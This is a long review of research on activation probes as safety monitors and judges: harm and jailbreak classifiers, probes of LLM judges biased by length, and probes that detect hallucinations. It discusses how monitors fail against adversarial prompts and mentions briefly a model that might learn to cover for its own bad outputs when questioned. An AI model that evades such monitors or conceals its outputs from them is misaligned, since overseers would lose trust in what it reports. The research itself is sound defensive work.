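| One retrained layer | 4.25%* | About equal to the 25% classifier |

*Anthropic kept the design of its models confidential, so these costs are illustrative.

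The mean did badly because it averages a dangerous sentence in a long prompt with many harmless ones. The moving average avoids this by reporting the highest value that a running score reaches. At each token, the running score becomes half the new token's score plus half the previous running score. One token that scores 1 among zeros produces a maximum of 0.5, and three in a row produce 0.875. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the mean of the same three scores would be 0.003. The mean suited McKenzie and colleagues' label because that label described a whole conversation, whereas a request for a weapon may occupy only one line of a prompt.

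For another probe, the team appended a paragraph asking whether the conversation contained harmful biological information, then probed the last token. This probe was about as accurate as the moving-average probe, but processing the question meant it used about 30 times as much compute, by the illustrative figures. Its compute overhead was 3%, more than that of the 2% classifier, which it only somewhat outperformed.

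### Retraining one layer

The best low-compute method in the Anthropic experiment adds a copy of the guarded model's final layer and trains it on the labelled prompts. Both final layers use the output of the same earlier layers. The original produces the reply, while the copy answers an added question with "harmful" or "not". Training the copy leaves the production model unchanged.

A retrained layer falls between a linear probe and a full evaluator. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of the activations. A retrained layer can combine them in more complicated ways and move information between tokens, so it might connect an innocent-looking code word with the sentence that explains it. But it has to start from what the earlier layers computed for the model's usual work. A fine-tuned evaluator can change how it processes the text from the first layer on, but it requires a complete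 run of its own.

Cunningham and colleagues say in their summary that the retrained layer outperformed the classifier a quarter of the size of the guarded model, but in their results section they call the two similar. The layer's illustrative cost was about a sixth of the classifier's. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers brought no clear improvement. On data like the training set, the partly retrained models performed worse than fully trained models with the same test performance. The team's explanation is that a layer on top of a large model inherits representations that generalise better to new disguises.

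Using either the moving-average probe or the retrained layer as a first filter for the full-sized classifier cut compute by more than a factor of ten with no significant loss in performance. The probe was the better first filter when the available compute was below 5% of what the largest classifier uses. Some of these pairs slightly outperformed the large classifier alone, because the filter removed harmless prompts that the large classifier would have flagged.

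The team acknowledges that the smaller classifiers in this experiment might have done better with more training. The human attackers had also been working against a different system and didn't know about the probes, so the test can't show what happens when an attacker targets the probe. Anthropic continued this work in a production system. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that linear probes in that system were about as robust as fine-tuned classifiers on a fixed set of jailbreaks.

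### More complex probes against off-the-shelf LLMs

Retraining a layer is one way to go beyond a weighted sum. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) uses another, adding products of activations to the linear formula. Suppose one number in an activation is high when a text mentions poison, and another is high when the user asks for instructions. A linear probe gives a murder mystery about a poisoning a high score because of the first number alone. The product of the two numbers is high only when both are high.

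Their "truncated polynomial classifier" extends this to products of up to five numbers. A weight for every possible pair in a vector of 5,376 numbers would already take nearly 29 million weights. To save space, the classifier projects the activation onto 64 learned directions at each degree k and raises the results to the power k:

score = b + w·x + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ (uₖᵣ·x)ᵏ, with k from 2 to 5 and r from 1 to 64

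Here uₖᵣ is a learned direction and λₖᵣ is its weight. The whole classifier has 1.4 million weights, compared with 5,377 for the linear probe. Oldfield and colleagues train the linear part first, freeze it, then train the squared terms, and so on, so a developer can stop after any degree and still have a working classifier. The system can also decide where to stop for each prompt. It stops after the linear part if that gives a confident prediction, and otherwise computes the next degree. On Gemma-3-27B, this was often as accurate as computing the complete formula, and it took slightly more computation than a linear probe.

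The data came from WildGuardMix, which has 86,800 training prompts and 1,700 test prompts, many of them written to mislead a classifier. The measure is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged prompts that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful prompts that the classifier flags). Across four models, the polynomial's test F1 was 0.04 to 1.35 percentage points higher than the linear probe's. For some kinds of harm, such as requests for private information about individuals, its accuracy was almost 10 points higher.

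These gains are small compared with the drop between datasets. The linear probe on Gemma-3-27B had an F1 of 97.8% on prompts held out from the training set, but 88.0% on the test prompts.

Oldfield and colleagues then gave the test prompts to three general LLMs and two guard models, which are LLMs trained to detect harmful content. The probes in this comparison use layer 40 of Gemma-3-27B.

| Monitor | F1 on WildGuardMix |
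|---|---|
| Polynomial probe | 88.5% |
| Linear probe | 86.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.6% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 83.2% |
| o3-mini | 82.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters) | 76.9% |
| ShieldGemma (2 billion parameters) | 69.9% |

A linear probe with about five thousand weights tied with GPT-4o-mini, since a difference of 0.2 points is too small to mean much on 1,700 prompts. Oldfield and colleagues call the comparison preliminary because they had not fine-tuned the LLMs on prompts like these or put much effort into the instructions. All three general LLMs are also small or inexpensive models that newer ones were already overtaking in 2025, so the table doesn't show how a probe would compare with a current LLM.

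Results on other datasets show how much the missing fine-tuning may matter. Oldfield and colleagues ran the same probes on ToxicChat, where about 7% of prompts are labeled toxic. The linear probe found 79% of the toxic prompts, but two thirds of its flags were wrong by ToxicChat's labels. For the polynomial probe, 56% of the flags were wrong. The probes flagged a request for "bikini wallpapers", for example, which is labeled acceptable in ToxicChat. The probes had learned WildGuardMix's specific boundary between harmful and harmless, which gave them an advantage on that dataset over LLMs that had only a general safety policy.

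### Asking the model outright

A developer who already has a capable model can ask it whether a conversation is harmful. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) at OpenAI studied when this works better than a probe on the same model. They used one version of GPT-4o for all their experiments. They tested detection of harassment and violence using a set of 2,610 passages that experts had labelled by hand for several kinds of forbidden content. They also tested two tasks unrelated to harm: telling positive film reviews from negative ones, and telling GPT-4o's correct answers to obscure factual questions from its wrong ones.

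The direct method was to give GPT-4o the passage, ask a question such as whether it contained violence, and compare the model's scores for "Yes" and "No". This method needs no labels, and it was hard to beat when there was little training data. With more labels, ordinary probes on the last token matched it and could outperform it. On the factual questions, every kind of probe did much better than asking the model.

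Tillman and Mossing also combined the two methods. In "prompted probing", the model reads the passage and the question, and the developer trains a probe on the activation at the last token instead of using the model's answer. They suggest that the question makes the model gather the relevant information at that token. The labels then teach the probe where to put the boundary between "Yes" and "No", which the model's own answer may get wrong. Prompted probing needed the fewest labels of any kind of probe, and its advantage over an ordinary probe was largest when labels were scarce. It also matched or beat the ordinary probe in all four tests on new kinds of text, in which the probes were trained on English passages and tested on other languages, or trained on one format and tested on another.

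Tillman and Mossing's method loses most of the saving that makes probes attractive. They rewrote each conversation as plain text before adding the question, so GPT-4o had to read the whole conversation again. If the question comes only at the end, many questions can share that second reading, so checking a hundred categories of harm takes one extra pass over the conversation and a hundred short passes over the questions. If the question also comes at the start, each category needs its own full pass. Results were nearly as good with the question only at the end.

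Leaving the conversation unchanged avoids the second reading. The Anthropic team did this with its added question, at an estimated overhead of 3%. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) uses a similar method, which branches off from the model's stored state after the user's message, runs the instruction, takes the activation and discards the branch. The paper also examines whether the specific criterion in the instruction matters, or whether any instruction to classify would work as well.

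Tillman and Mossing object that any method that questions the model might prompt it to cover for its own bad outputs, if it had learned to do so. They saw no sign of this in GPT-4o. An ordinary probe can't trigger this behaviour because it adds no question.

### Whether sparse autoencoders add anything

A sparse autoencoder might make probing easier, because each of its features is supposed to represent one recognisable thing. Tillman and Mossing trained one with 512,000 features on 136 billion tokens of text, then on 7.7 billion tokens of chat. They took each feature's highest value across the tokens of each passage, kept the 1,000 features whose values differed most between positive and negative examples, and fitted a linear probe to those.

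With plenty of labels, this method did about as well as prompted probing, and it didn't need a question. Combining the two helped little. The method was weaker on film reviews when labels were scarce, and in two of the four tests on new kinds of text it did worse than an ordinary probe with similar accuracy on familiar text. Tillman and Mossing recommend it to developers who have the resources to train a sparse autoencoder but not to run extra computation on each conversation.

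Even that recommendation may be too favorable to sparse autoencoder features, because some of their apparent benefit may come from covering the whole passage. Tillman and Mossing's ordinary probe used only the last token, a method that consistently did badly for McKenzie and colleagues. Tillman and Mossing also tried the mean and the maximum of the raw activations, and both did worse than the last token. They didn't try learned attention weights, which also let a probe draw on every token, without a sparse autoencoder.

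### How the LLM's treatment affects the result

Tillman and Mossing found that probes trained on enough labels outperformed a prompted model of the same kind. In McKenzie and colleagues' experiment, probes on Llama-3.3-70B outperformed the prompted model only after training on examples from the test datasets. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the results differ because their probes had to generalize from synthetic data to real conversations and because they put more work into their prompts. They wrote four prompt templates and chose one for each LLM by testing them on development data. The choice of template could greatly change the smaller models' results. Tillman and Mossing say they put little effort into their prompts and so probably underestimated the prompted model.

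In a separate test by McKenzie and colleagues, letting the LLM reason before it answered raised Gemma-3-12B's AUROC from 0.908 to 0.959 but lowered Llama-3.3-70B's from 0.970 to 0.928. The paper reports higher scores for the prompted models in this test than in its main comparison, so these figures are comparable only with one another. In Tillman and Mossing's experiment, adding worked examples to the prompt didn't improve GPT-4o's answers and tended to worsen them on the moderation tasks.

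Fine-tuning can teach an LLM evaluator the labelling rules, but if it is done poorly, the probe can look good by comparison. When McKenzie and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-12B, changing one training setting raised its AUROC on the tool-use conversations from below 0.7 to about 0.9. Tillman and Mossing didn't fine-tune an evaluator, but they report anecdotally that a much smaller moderation model, fine-tuned on a larger dataset, matched or slightly beat their best methods. Of the experiments here, Anthropic's gives the LLMs the best chance, because it trained models of several sizes on the same data as the probes. Its linear probe matched an LLM about 2% the size of the guarded model, a smaller fraction than in any of the other experiments.

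### Who wrote the labels

In the high-stakes experiment, GPT-4o labelled both the training data and the test data. A probe can therefore score well by learning GPT-4o's pattern of labelling, while a prompted Llama has not been trained on those labels. The team checked the labels by hand on 20 examples from each test set. Its members agreed with GPT-4o 87% of the time and with one another 78% of the time, so the labels are reasonable, but the concept is vague. On Aya Redteaming, where the probes did well against most LLMs, the human labellers agreed on only 58% of cases. Given this disagreement, differences of a point or two in AUROC are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

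A more recent paper, *CG-Probes* (2026), compared probes with LLMs on real questions from patients, using clinicians' ratings as the standard, and GPT-5.4 did better than the probes. Weighted kappa measured their agreement with the clinicians. It is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and it penalises large disagreements more than small ones. On the study's three scales, GPT-5.4 scored 0.73, 0.98 and 0.84, and the probes scored 0.65, 0.81 and 0.58. Oncologists agreed with one another at 0.78, 0.96 and 0.82, so GPT-5.4 was close to the human level on the first scale and slightly above it on the others. These probes used the output of text-embedding models, which turn a text into a vector for searching and sorting, so an own-model probe might have done better. The embedding probes still matched a 20-billion-parameter guard model on the first scale and beat it on the second.

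The choice of benchmark can affect results as much as the choice of method. In *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), probes on Llama-3.1-8B reached an F1 of 99% on one collection of harmful content, 84% on another and 83% on a third.

### Harm that the model would have refused anyway

Benchmarks of harmful prompts usually give a monitor full credit for flagging a request that the guarded model would have refused, although that flag prevents very little in a real product. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) tests seven monitors, two of them activation probes, on 647 harmful requests to Gemma-4-31B. It calculates each monitor's detection rate separately for the requests that Gemma refuses and those it answers. The monitors mostly catch requests that Gemma refuses.

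This problem affects LLM evaluators as well as probes, but probes may be more prone to it. A model trained to refuse harmful requests probably represents the difference between what it will refuse and what it will answer, and a probe could learn that difference instead of harm. The activation-based monitors in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) had no advantage over the guarded model's own behaviour at the same false alarm rate. To measure what a monitor adds, a developer should therefore count the harmful requests that the monitor catches and the model would have answered.

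## Experiments on grading the quality of answers

Unlike a harm monitor, which usually gives a yes or a no, a judge of quality often has to rank answers that are all acceptable, such as two replies that both state the returns policy correctly but differ in clarity. Judges' written scores are poor at this, so several teams have tried reading the judge's activations instead. The judge in these experiments is a separate model that reads the finished answer, so the probes are reader-model probes. They save much less computation than own-model probes, and the main question is whether they are more accurate than the judge's written verdict.

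### Faults in written scores

*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 judge models on 5,000 prompts. Each prompt came with two answers, one of which GPT-4 had preferred. The judges saw one answer at a time, wrote feedback and then gave a score. Each judge did this ten times per answer, with its words chosen partly at random. The most consistent judges, which had about 70 billion parameters, gave an answer its most common score in 70% to 80% of runs. Two smaller judges did so in only 40% to 50% of runs.

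The scores also bunched near the top of the scale. Some of the strongest judges gave even the worse answers an average of 7 to 8 out of 10, which left little room to score the better ones higher. On a scale of 1 to 5, Llama 70B scored the preferred answer higher in 50.1% of pairs, the same in 42.5% and lower in 7.4%. InternLM2.5 20B tied 69% of pairs. A scale of 1 to 10 cut Llama's ties to 27%, but it then scored the preferred answer lower in 11.7% of pairs.

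A developer can avoid most ties by showing the judge both answers and asking which is better, but then the verdict may depend on which answer comes first. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) measured this effect in 50 open-weight judges on eight benchmarks with human labels. The judges agreed with the labels 57.7% of the time. Running each pair in both orders and averaging the results raised agreement to 62.5%.

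Some of these faults can be fixed without using activations. Always taking the judge's most probable token gives the same score every time, though not necessarily a better one. Averaging the scores from both orders cancels a consistent preference for the first answer, but requires running the judge twice. Neither fix helps when a judge gives two different answers the same score.

### Reading a score before the judge writes it

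Suppose a judge is about to score two of the shop's replies. For the first, it assigns probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 to the scores 7, 8 and 9. For the second, the probabilities are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. Both replies will most likely get an 8. But Girrbach and colleagues' first alternative, the probability-weighted rating, separates them:

rating = Σ i · p(i), where p(i) is the probability of score i

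The first method gives the first reply 7.8 and the second 8.2. The second method asks the judge whether the answer is good and uses the probability of "yes" as the rating. The third is a linear probe on the activation at the position where the score would appear, trained to separate preferred answers from rejected ones. All three skip the written feedback and always give the same answer the same score, but only the third needs activations or training.

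The table shows how often each method ranked the preferred answer higher, averaged over ten collections of answer pairs. The team broke ties between written scores at random.

| Judge | Written score, 1 to 10 | Weighted rating | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) | 74% | 80% | 76% | 80% |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 64% | 78% | 78% |
| Prometheus 7B | 66% | 0%* | 7%* | 73% |
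| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 80% | 75% | not tested |
| Selene-1 70B | 78% | 82% | 74% | not tested |

*Prometheus, a model fine-tuned for judging, did not follow the prompts for these ratings.

On Phi-4, the probe did no better than the weighted rating, which needs no labels. The probe did better on the judges whose probabilities were unreliable. A developer with access to token probabilities should therefore try the weighted rating first, and train a probe if that fails.

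Girrbach and colleagues also had the judges rank 22 models' answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and compared their rankings with GPT-5-Mini's. With Phi-4 as the judge, the rank correlation was 0.38 for written scores, 0.42 for the weighted rating and 0.43 for the probe. The highest correlation for any judge was 0.48, so no method agreed closely with GPT-5-Mini.

The team trained probes without any quality labels by treating strong models' answers as good and weak models' answers as bad. On answer pairs, these probes came within a point of those trained on GPT-4's preferences. In the ranking test, the correlation on Phi-4 dropped from 0.43 to 0.33. Part of the drop may come from the test prompts, which were from the same collection as GPT-4's preferences. Another possible cause is that the probe learned to recognise the strong models' style.

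Probes were worse at giving absolute grades. Their scores had a correlation of 0.46 or 0.47 with reference grades, compared with 0.59 for Phi-4's written scores. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that training a probe to separate good replies from bad ones pushes its scores towards the two extremes. A probe like this can pick the better of two replies, but the shop shouldn't use it to decide whether a reply deserves a 3 or a 4.

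### Contrast pairs

A probe on a single activation has to find the judgement among everything else that the activation represents, such as the topic and the wording. Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, remove much of this with contrast pairs, which are two copies of a prompt that end in opposite answers. If the shop wanted to know which of two replies is clearer, the steps would be:

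1. Write a prompt that contains both replies, as Choice 1 and Choice 2, and asks which is clearer.
2. Add an answer to each copy of the prompt, so that one copy ends in "Choice 1" and the other in "Choice 2".
3. Run both copies through the model and take the activation at the last token of each.
4. Do this for many pairs of replies. Subtract the average of all the activations that end in "1" from each of them, and do the same for those that end in "2".
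5. For each pair of replies, subtract the second centred activation from the first.

Here is an example with activations of only two numbers. In comparison A the first reply is clearer, and in B the second is.

| | Ends in "1" | Ends in "2" | Centred "1" | Centred "2" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (5, 4) | (5, 1) | (1.5, 1) | (1.5, −1) | (0, 2) |
| B | (2, 2) | (2, 3) | (−1.5, −1) | (−1.5, 1) | (0, −2) |

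The first number represents the topic and is the same in both copies, so the subtraction removes it. The second number depends partly on which digit the copy ends in and partly on whether that answer fits the two replies. Centring removes the effect of the digit, which is the same in every comparison. The sign of what remains shows which reply is clearer.

Real activations leave thousands of numbers at this point. With labels, a developer fits a logistic probe to the differences:

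P(first reply is better) = sigmoid(w · difference)

Without labels, the developer uses the direction along which the differences vary most, known as the first principal component. This works only if the judgement is the largest source of variation left after the subtraction. The calculation also doesn't determine which end of the direction means "first reply", so the developer has to settle that with a few labels or the model's own answers.

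Maiya and colleagues compared these probes with prompting the model to choose the better answer. They took the model's choice from the probabilities of "1" and "2", averaged over both orders of the answers. They first used MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers that people had compared. Both kinds of probe reached an F1 of about 0.8, higher than prompting. The human judges agreed with one another 80% of the time on this task.

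The main experiment covered 15 models with 0.5 to 123 billion parameters. Three datasets contained people's ratings of summaries and stories for qualities such as coherence, and three tested common sense with questions such as which ending fits a story. The unsupervised probes beat prompting in every case except the smallest Qwen model. Within a model family, an unsupervised probe on a small model almost always beat prompting on a much larger one.

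Supervised probes, trained on 5,000 labelled comparisons, did even better. They also beat versions of Gemma 2 fine-tuned on the same number of examples, at all three model sizes. The lead was large on text quality but small on common sense. Maiya and colleagues expect fine-tuning to overtake the probes with enough labels.

The probes need two forward passes per comparison, the same number as the prompting they outperform. An efficient server could reduce the computation for a contrast pair by processing the shared text once and keeping the result, since the two copies are identical up to the last token. It can't do that when it swaps the order of the replies, because the texts differ from the first reply onwards.

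Removing the probe's direction from the models' activations hardly changed their verdicts, so the models may not use the information that the probe reads.

### Judges misled by length

Probes outperform judges' verdicts by the largest margin on pairs of answers designed to fool the judge. In the adversarial part of LLMBar, a benchmark of how well answers follow instructions, the worse answer looks better on the surface. Mukherjee and Sitaram's 50 judges agreed with the human labels on only 45.6% of these pairs after averaging over both orders of the answers, while probes trained on the same judges' activations reached 84.6%.

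Always choosing the shorter answer would have scored 79.9% on this benchmark, so a probe trained on it could get most of its accuracy from length alone. To check, Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, such as formatting, before training the probes. Accuracy dropped to 68.6%, which preserved just over half of the probes' lead over chance. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored 50.7%.

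The table compares the probe with the order-averaged verdict on all eight benchmarks. It also shows the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the answers' lengths.

| Benchmark | Length only | Verdict, both orders | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96% | 68.4% | 90.7% |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 80% | 45.6% | 84.6% |
| RewardBench, easy part | 77% | 81.5% | 87.9% |
| MT-Bench | 62% | 69.7% | 75.6% |
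| Chatbot Arena | 59% | 61.6% | 63.1% |
| JudgeBench | 52% | 54.5% | 54.8% |
| PKU safety data | 51% | 60.8% | 64.7% |
| HH-RLHF | 49% | 58.2% | 55.5% |

The probe's lead is largest where length predicts the label, though on RewardBench 2 the length classifier beats the probe. Across the eight benchmarks, the rank correlation between the length classifier's accuracy and the gain from a smaller version of the probe is 0.90. Mukherjee and Sitaram suggest reading activations when length alone predicts at least 75% of the labels, but they say others should recheck this threshold in new settings. The shop can run this test on its labelled replies before it builds a probe. Its data may well resemble the preferences that Chatbot Arena collects from ordinary users, on which the probe gained only 1.5 points.

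Mukherjee and Sitaram also removed the length bias from the judges themselves by deleting the direction in their activations that represents length. This did not make the judges agree with people more often. Recovering the better judgement required a trained probe.

A judge that grades one answer at a time can't be biased toward the longer or the first of two. Mukherjee and Sitaram predicted that a probe would have no advantage here, and tested this on two benchmarks in Indian languages where people had graded single answers. The probes' scores followed the human grades no better than the judges' written scores did. Girrbach and colleagues also got weak results on absolute grades, which is consistent with this finding, but they explain their results differently.

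### What the labels do

A probe trained on one benchmark may fail on another. Mukherjee and Sitaram report that accuracy fell by 0.29 when they applied a probe to a new benchmark without any labels from it. Each kind of comparison therefore needs its own labelled set. Moving a probe between judges on the same benchmark worked somewhat better. A probe fitted on other judges and applied to a new one raised agreement with people by 0.08 on LLMBar, but slightly lowered it on two other benchmarks.

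Maiya and colleagues' unsupervised probes transferred much better. On the test of story endings, they scored 0.98 or 0.99 whichever other dataset the training pairs came from, while supervised probes scored between 0.71 and 0.99. The unsupervised probes' directions were also similar across datasets, while the supervised probes' directions had almost nothing in common. Training with labels seems to fit a probe to the details of one dataset. That could also explain the failure in Mukherjee and Sitaram's experiment, since a probe that learns to favour short answers on LLMBar will misjudge answers wherever people prefer longer ones.

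The same labels could instead be used to fine-tune the judge, and the two studies disagree about whether this works better than a probe. Mukherjee and Sitaram gave each method 256 labels. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, raised mean accuracy from 55.0% to 72.4%, while a probe with 41 parameters reached 63.4%. In Maiya and colleagues' experiment, probes beat LoRA at every size. Mukherjee and Sitaram also retrained all the weights of a 24-billion-parameter judge on 3,349 labels. Its accuracy fell from 70.0% to 65.9%, while a probe on the original judge reached 75.3%. The researchers hadn't adjusted the training settings and don't claim that probes beat careful fine-tuning. As with the harm monitors, which method ranks higher depends heavily on how well the researchers fine-tuned.

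Rewriting the prompt takes fewer resources than either method. Across 24 combinations of judge and benchmark, instructing the judge to ignore length and position gave 61.7% accuracy, compared with 68.2% for the probe. Nearly all of the probe's advantage came from the two benchmarks where length was most misleading.

### Creative and specialised writing

*JudgeBreak* covers a wider range of writing, with 95 tests on creative work, summaries, safety, ten languages and 33 genres. Probes on Qwen3-32B chose the better text in 78.1% of pairs on average. The best reward model (a model trained to score answers by how much people would like them) and a GPT-5.4 judge without worked examples reached at most 70.1%. The probes came first in only 43 of the 95 tests, so their higher average must depend heavily on large wins in a minority of tests.

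The probes' largest lead over the reward models was on creative writing that experts had graded. The probes were right 96% of the time, and the reward models only 11% to 15%. A reward model that is wrong this consistently is responding to a real difference between the texts but scoring the worse text higher. Anyone with a few labelled pairs could reverse its choices and be right 85% to 89% of the time. Compared with these reversed choices, the probes' lead shrinks from about 80 percentage points to about ten.

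On academic reviews and advertising copy, probes scored 85% and the other methods scored 57%. A GPT-5.4 judge with an automatically optimised prompt narrowed the gap on some tasks, but its verdicts still depended on the order of the texts.

Choosing the right layer improved results by 8 points on average, as much as the probes' lead over the other methods. The best layer differed between model families, so a developer has to repeat the search for every new reader model. Where people disagreed about quality, no method did much better than chance. The highest accuracy was 57% on preferences from different cultures and on ratings of creativity.

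### Small readers trained on a large judge's scores

Most of the probes above were trained on labels from people, but a large judge model can supply the labels instead. In *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use labels from a large judge and read the activations of a much smaller model. They propose that evaluating an answer takes much less "semantic capacity" than writing one. A writer has to plan and keep a long text coherent, while a judge may only have to notice an inconsistency. If they are right, a model too weak to write a good evaluation could still have the necessary information in its activations.

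Their procedure, INSPECTOR, starts with answers by Llama-3-8B to school maths problems (GSM8K), competition maths problems (MATH) and graduate science questions (GPQA). DeepSeek-V3, the large judge, scores each answer from 1 to 5 for consistency with the question, logic, informativeness, fluency and factual accuracy. A small model then reads each answer with a short grading instruction. The team averages the small model's activations over the tokens, or combines them another way, and compresses the result to 50 numbers per layer. The team then adds a few statistics, ranks the layers by how well they predict the score, and tries several simple classifiers on the best ones. Averaging the activations and using logistic regression usually worked best.

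The table gives F1 averaged over the five qualities and three sets of questions. The two-way task is to separate scores of 4 and 5 from lower ones.

| Small model | Prompted, five scores | Probe, five scores | Prompted, two-way | Probe, two-way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 18% | 52% | 52% | 78% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 18% | 53% | 52% | 81% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23% | 51% | 58% | 78% |

Random guessing among five scores would give about 20%, so the prompted Qwen models were no better than chance. In the two-way task, a classifier that calls every answer low-quality gets 45%. The probes do far better than both baselines, and probing a model with 0.6 billion parameters works nearly as well as probing one with 8 billion. But the probes match DeepSeek-V3's exact score only about half the time, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that they closely approximate it.

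Li and colleagues recommend the two-way probe as a coarse filter and tested it as one. They ranked Llama-3-8B's answers with the probe and fine-tuned an older Llama model on the best ones. The results were similar to those of a model fine-tuned on answers ranked by DeepSeek-V3, and both models beat one fine-tuned on randomly selected answers.

The test sets were very small. Li and colleagues wanted the same number of examples for each score, so they cut every group to the size of the smallest. For fluency, DeepSeek-V3 gave a score of 5 to 7,317 of the GSM8K answers and a score of 1 to only 17. That left 85 examples, 17 of them for testing, so a single answer changes the accuracy by about 6 points. The largest test set had 142 examples.

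The probes also failed to transfer between the two kinds of maths problem. When Li and colleagues trained them on one kind and tested them on the other, Qwen3-1.7B's average two-way F1 fell from 80% to 46%, about what a classifier gets by calling everything low-quality. These figures contradict the paper's description of the results as comparable to the original ones.

These results only partly support the capacity hypothesis. The small models' activations contain information that their written scores leave out, but the probe learned from labelled examples that the prompted model didn't have. Fine-tuning Qwen3-0.6B on the same examples gave a two-way F1 of only 50%, perhaps because a few hundred examples are too few to train a whole model. A more direct test would check whether a small model's activations can separate right from wrong answers to questions that it can't solve itself.

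Agreement with DeepSeek-V3 is also different from accuracy. Suppose a large judge is right about 90% of answers, and a probe agrees with it on 80%. If the probe is equally likely to agree whether the judge is right or wrong, the probe is right 74% of the time, because it agrees with a correct verdict in 72% of cases and disagrees with a wrong one in 2%. Depending on how their mistakes overlap, the probe's accuracy could be anywhere from 70% to 90%.

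A probe can average out a judge's random errors, because they follow no pattern, but it will learn the systematic ones. If the shop's judge overrates replies with long apologies, a probe trained on its scores will overrate them too. If the shop then tests the probe against more of the judge's scores, these overrated replies will be marked as correct. Li and colleagues acknowledge that relying on a single judge may have biased their labels. The shop needs at least a test set that people have labelled to find such errors.

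### Two ways to save computation

Replacing a written verdict can save computation in two ways, the first of which is skipping the writing. Girrbach and colleagues' judges normally wrote detailed feedback before each score, and taking ratings from probabilities or activations makes that feedback unnecessary. In the earlier example of an 8-billion-parameter evaluator, 300 tokens of reasoning added about 40% to the computation. But Maiya and colleagues and Mukherjee and Sitaram compared their probes with judges that gave only a one-token verdict. These judges did almost no writing, so reading the activations of a model the same size as the judge saved no computation.

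The other saving comes from using a smaller model. DeepSeek-V3 has about 400 times as many parameters as Qwen3-1.7B, but it uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion for each token, so the small model needs about a twentieth of the computation per token. It still has to process the question, the answer and the grading instruction, and INSPECTOR repeats this for each of the five qualities.

A team that already runs a one-word evaluator on a small model would gain little from either saving. These experiments don't show whether a probe could grade a chatbot's answers from the activations the chatbot produces while writing them, because the experiments used only finished texts.

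## Experiments on what a model represents but does not say

Apart from cost, the main argument for own-model probes is that activations may differ even when the text is the same, as with the two chatbots that both wrote "60 days". Researchers have tested this on mistakes, which they can check against a correct answer, and on concealment, for which they often have no such reference.

### Uncertainty behind a confident answer

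One way to find out whether a model has a firm answer is to ask it the same question several times. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, give the example of the capital of France. A model with a firm answer says "Paris" every time, while a model without one might say Naples, then Rome, then Berlin. Comparing the words isn't enough, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" mean the same thing. Semantic entropy, a measure from earlier work, compares meanings instead:

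1. Sample about ten answers to the question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, according to a second language model.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, where pₖ is the share of answers in group k.

Suppose a customer asks how long the headphones' battery lasts, and the chatbot's instructions don't include the answer. If six of ten sampled answers mean 30 hours, three mean 40 and one means 20, the entropy is 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed.

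Sampling ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one, so Kossen and colleagues trained a linear probe to estimate entropy from a single answer. For each training question, they stored the activation near the end of one answer, then sampled ten more answers and used them to label the question as high or low entropy. They trained the probe to predict that label from the stored activation. Training doesn't require an answer key, so a developer can use any collection of questions.

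The probes separated high from low semantic entropy with an AUROC of 0.7 to 0.95, depending on the model and the questions. They did only slightly worse when they used the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. When the team gave Llama-2-7B a passage containing the answer to each trivia question, the model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates also fell, although it had not been trained on questions with passages. The highest scores are less impressive because they came from a medical dataset with many yes-or-no questions, which allow few different answers. A probe can therefore predict low entropy on them by recognising the type of question.

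These probes detected wrong answers about as well as probes trained directly on correctness, and better on kinds of question outside the training data. They did worse than sampling ten answers. Both methods can miss errors that the chatbot makes consistently, because semantic entropy measures consistency and is zero if the chatbot gives the same wrong battery life ten times.

### Invented names, dates and citations

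Kossen and colleagues' longest answers were about 100 characters, but a chatbot's reply can run to several paragraphs and mix true statements with invented ones. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) therefore scores each token as the model writes it, to detect invented entities such as people, dates, places and citations. The labels came from Claude 4 Sonnet, which searched the web for every entity in thousands of long answers and marked whether it found support.

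An entity's score is the highest score of any of its tokens. In "born in 2002", for instance, only the last two digits may be wrong. Training gradually shifts emphasis from every token in the entity to the highest-scoring one, so the probe doesn't have to give "born in" a high score too.

The table shows AUROC on Llama-3.3-70B. The "LoRA probe" combines the linear formula with LoRA fine-tuning of the model itself.

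| Test data | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Maths solutions | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The probes' advantage is clearest on long answers. On the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, a simple measure of uncertainty about the next token beat the linear probe on trivia, 0.94 to 0.92, and semantic entropy matched the probe on maths. A LoRA probe changes the model it monitors. Obeso and colleagues limited this by penalising changes to the model's output probabilities, and the altered 8-billion-parameter model matched the original in a comparison of answer quality.

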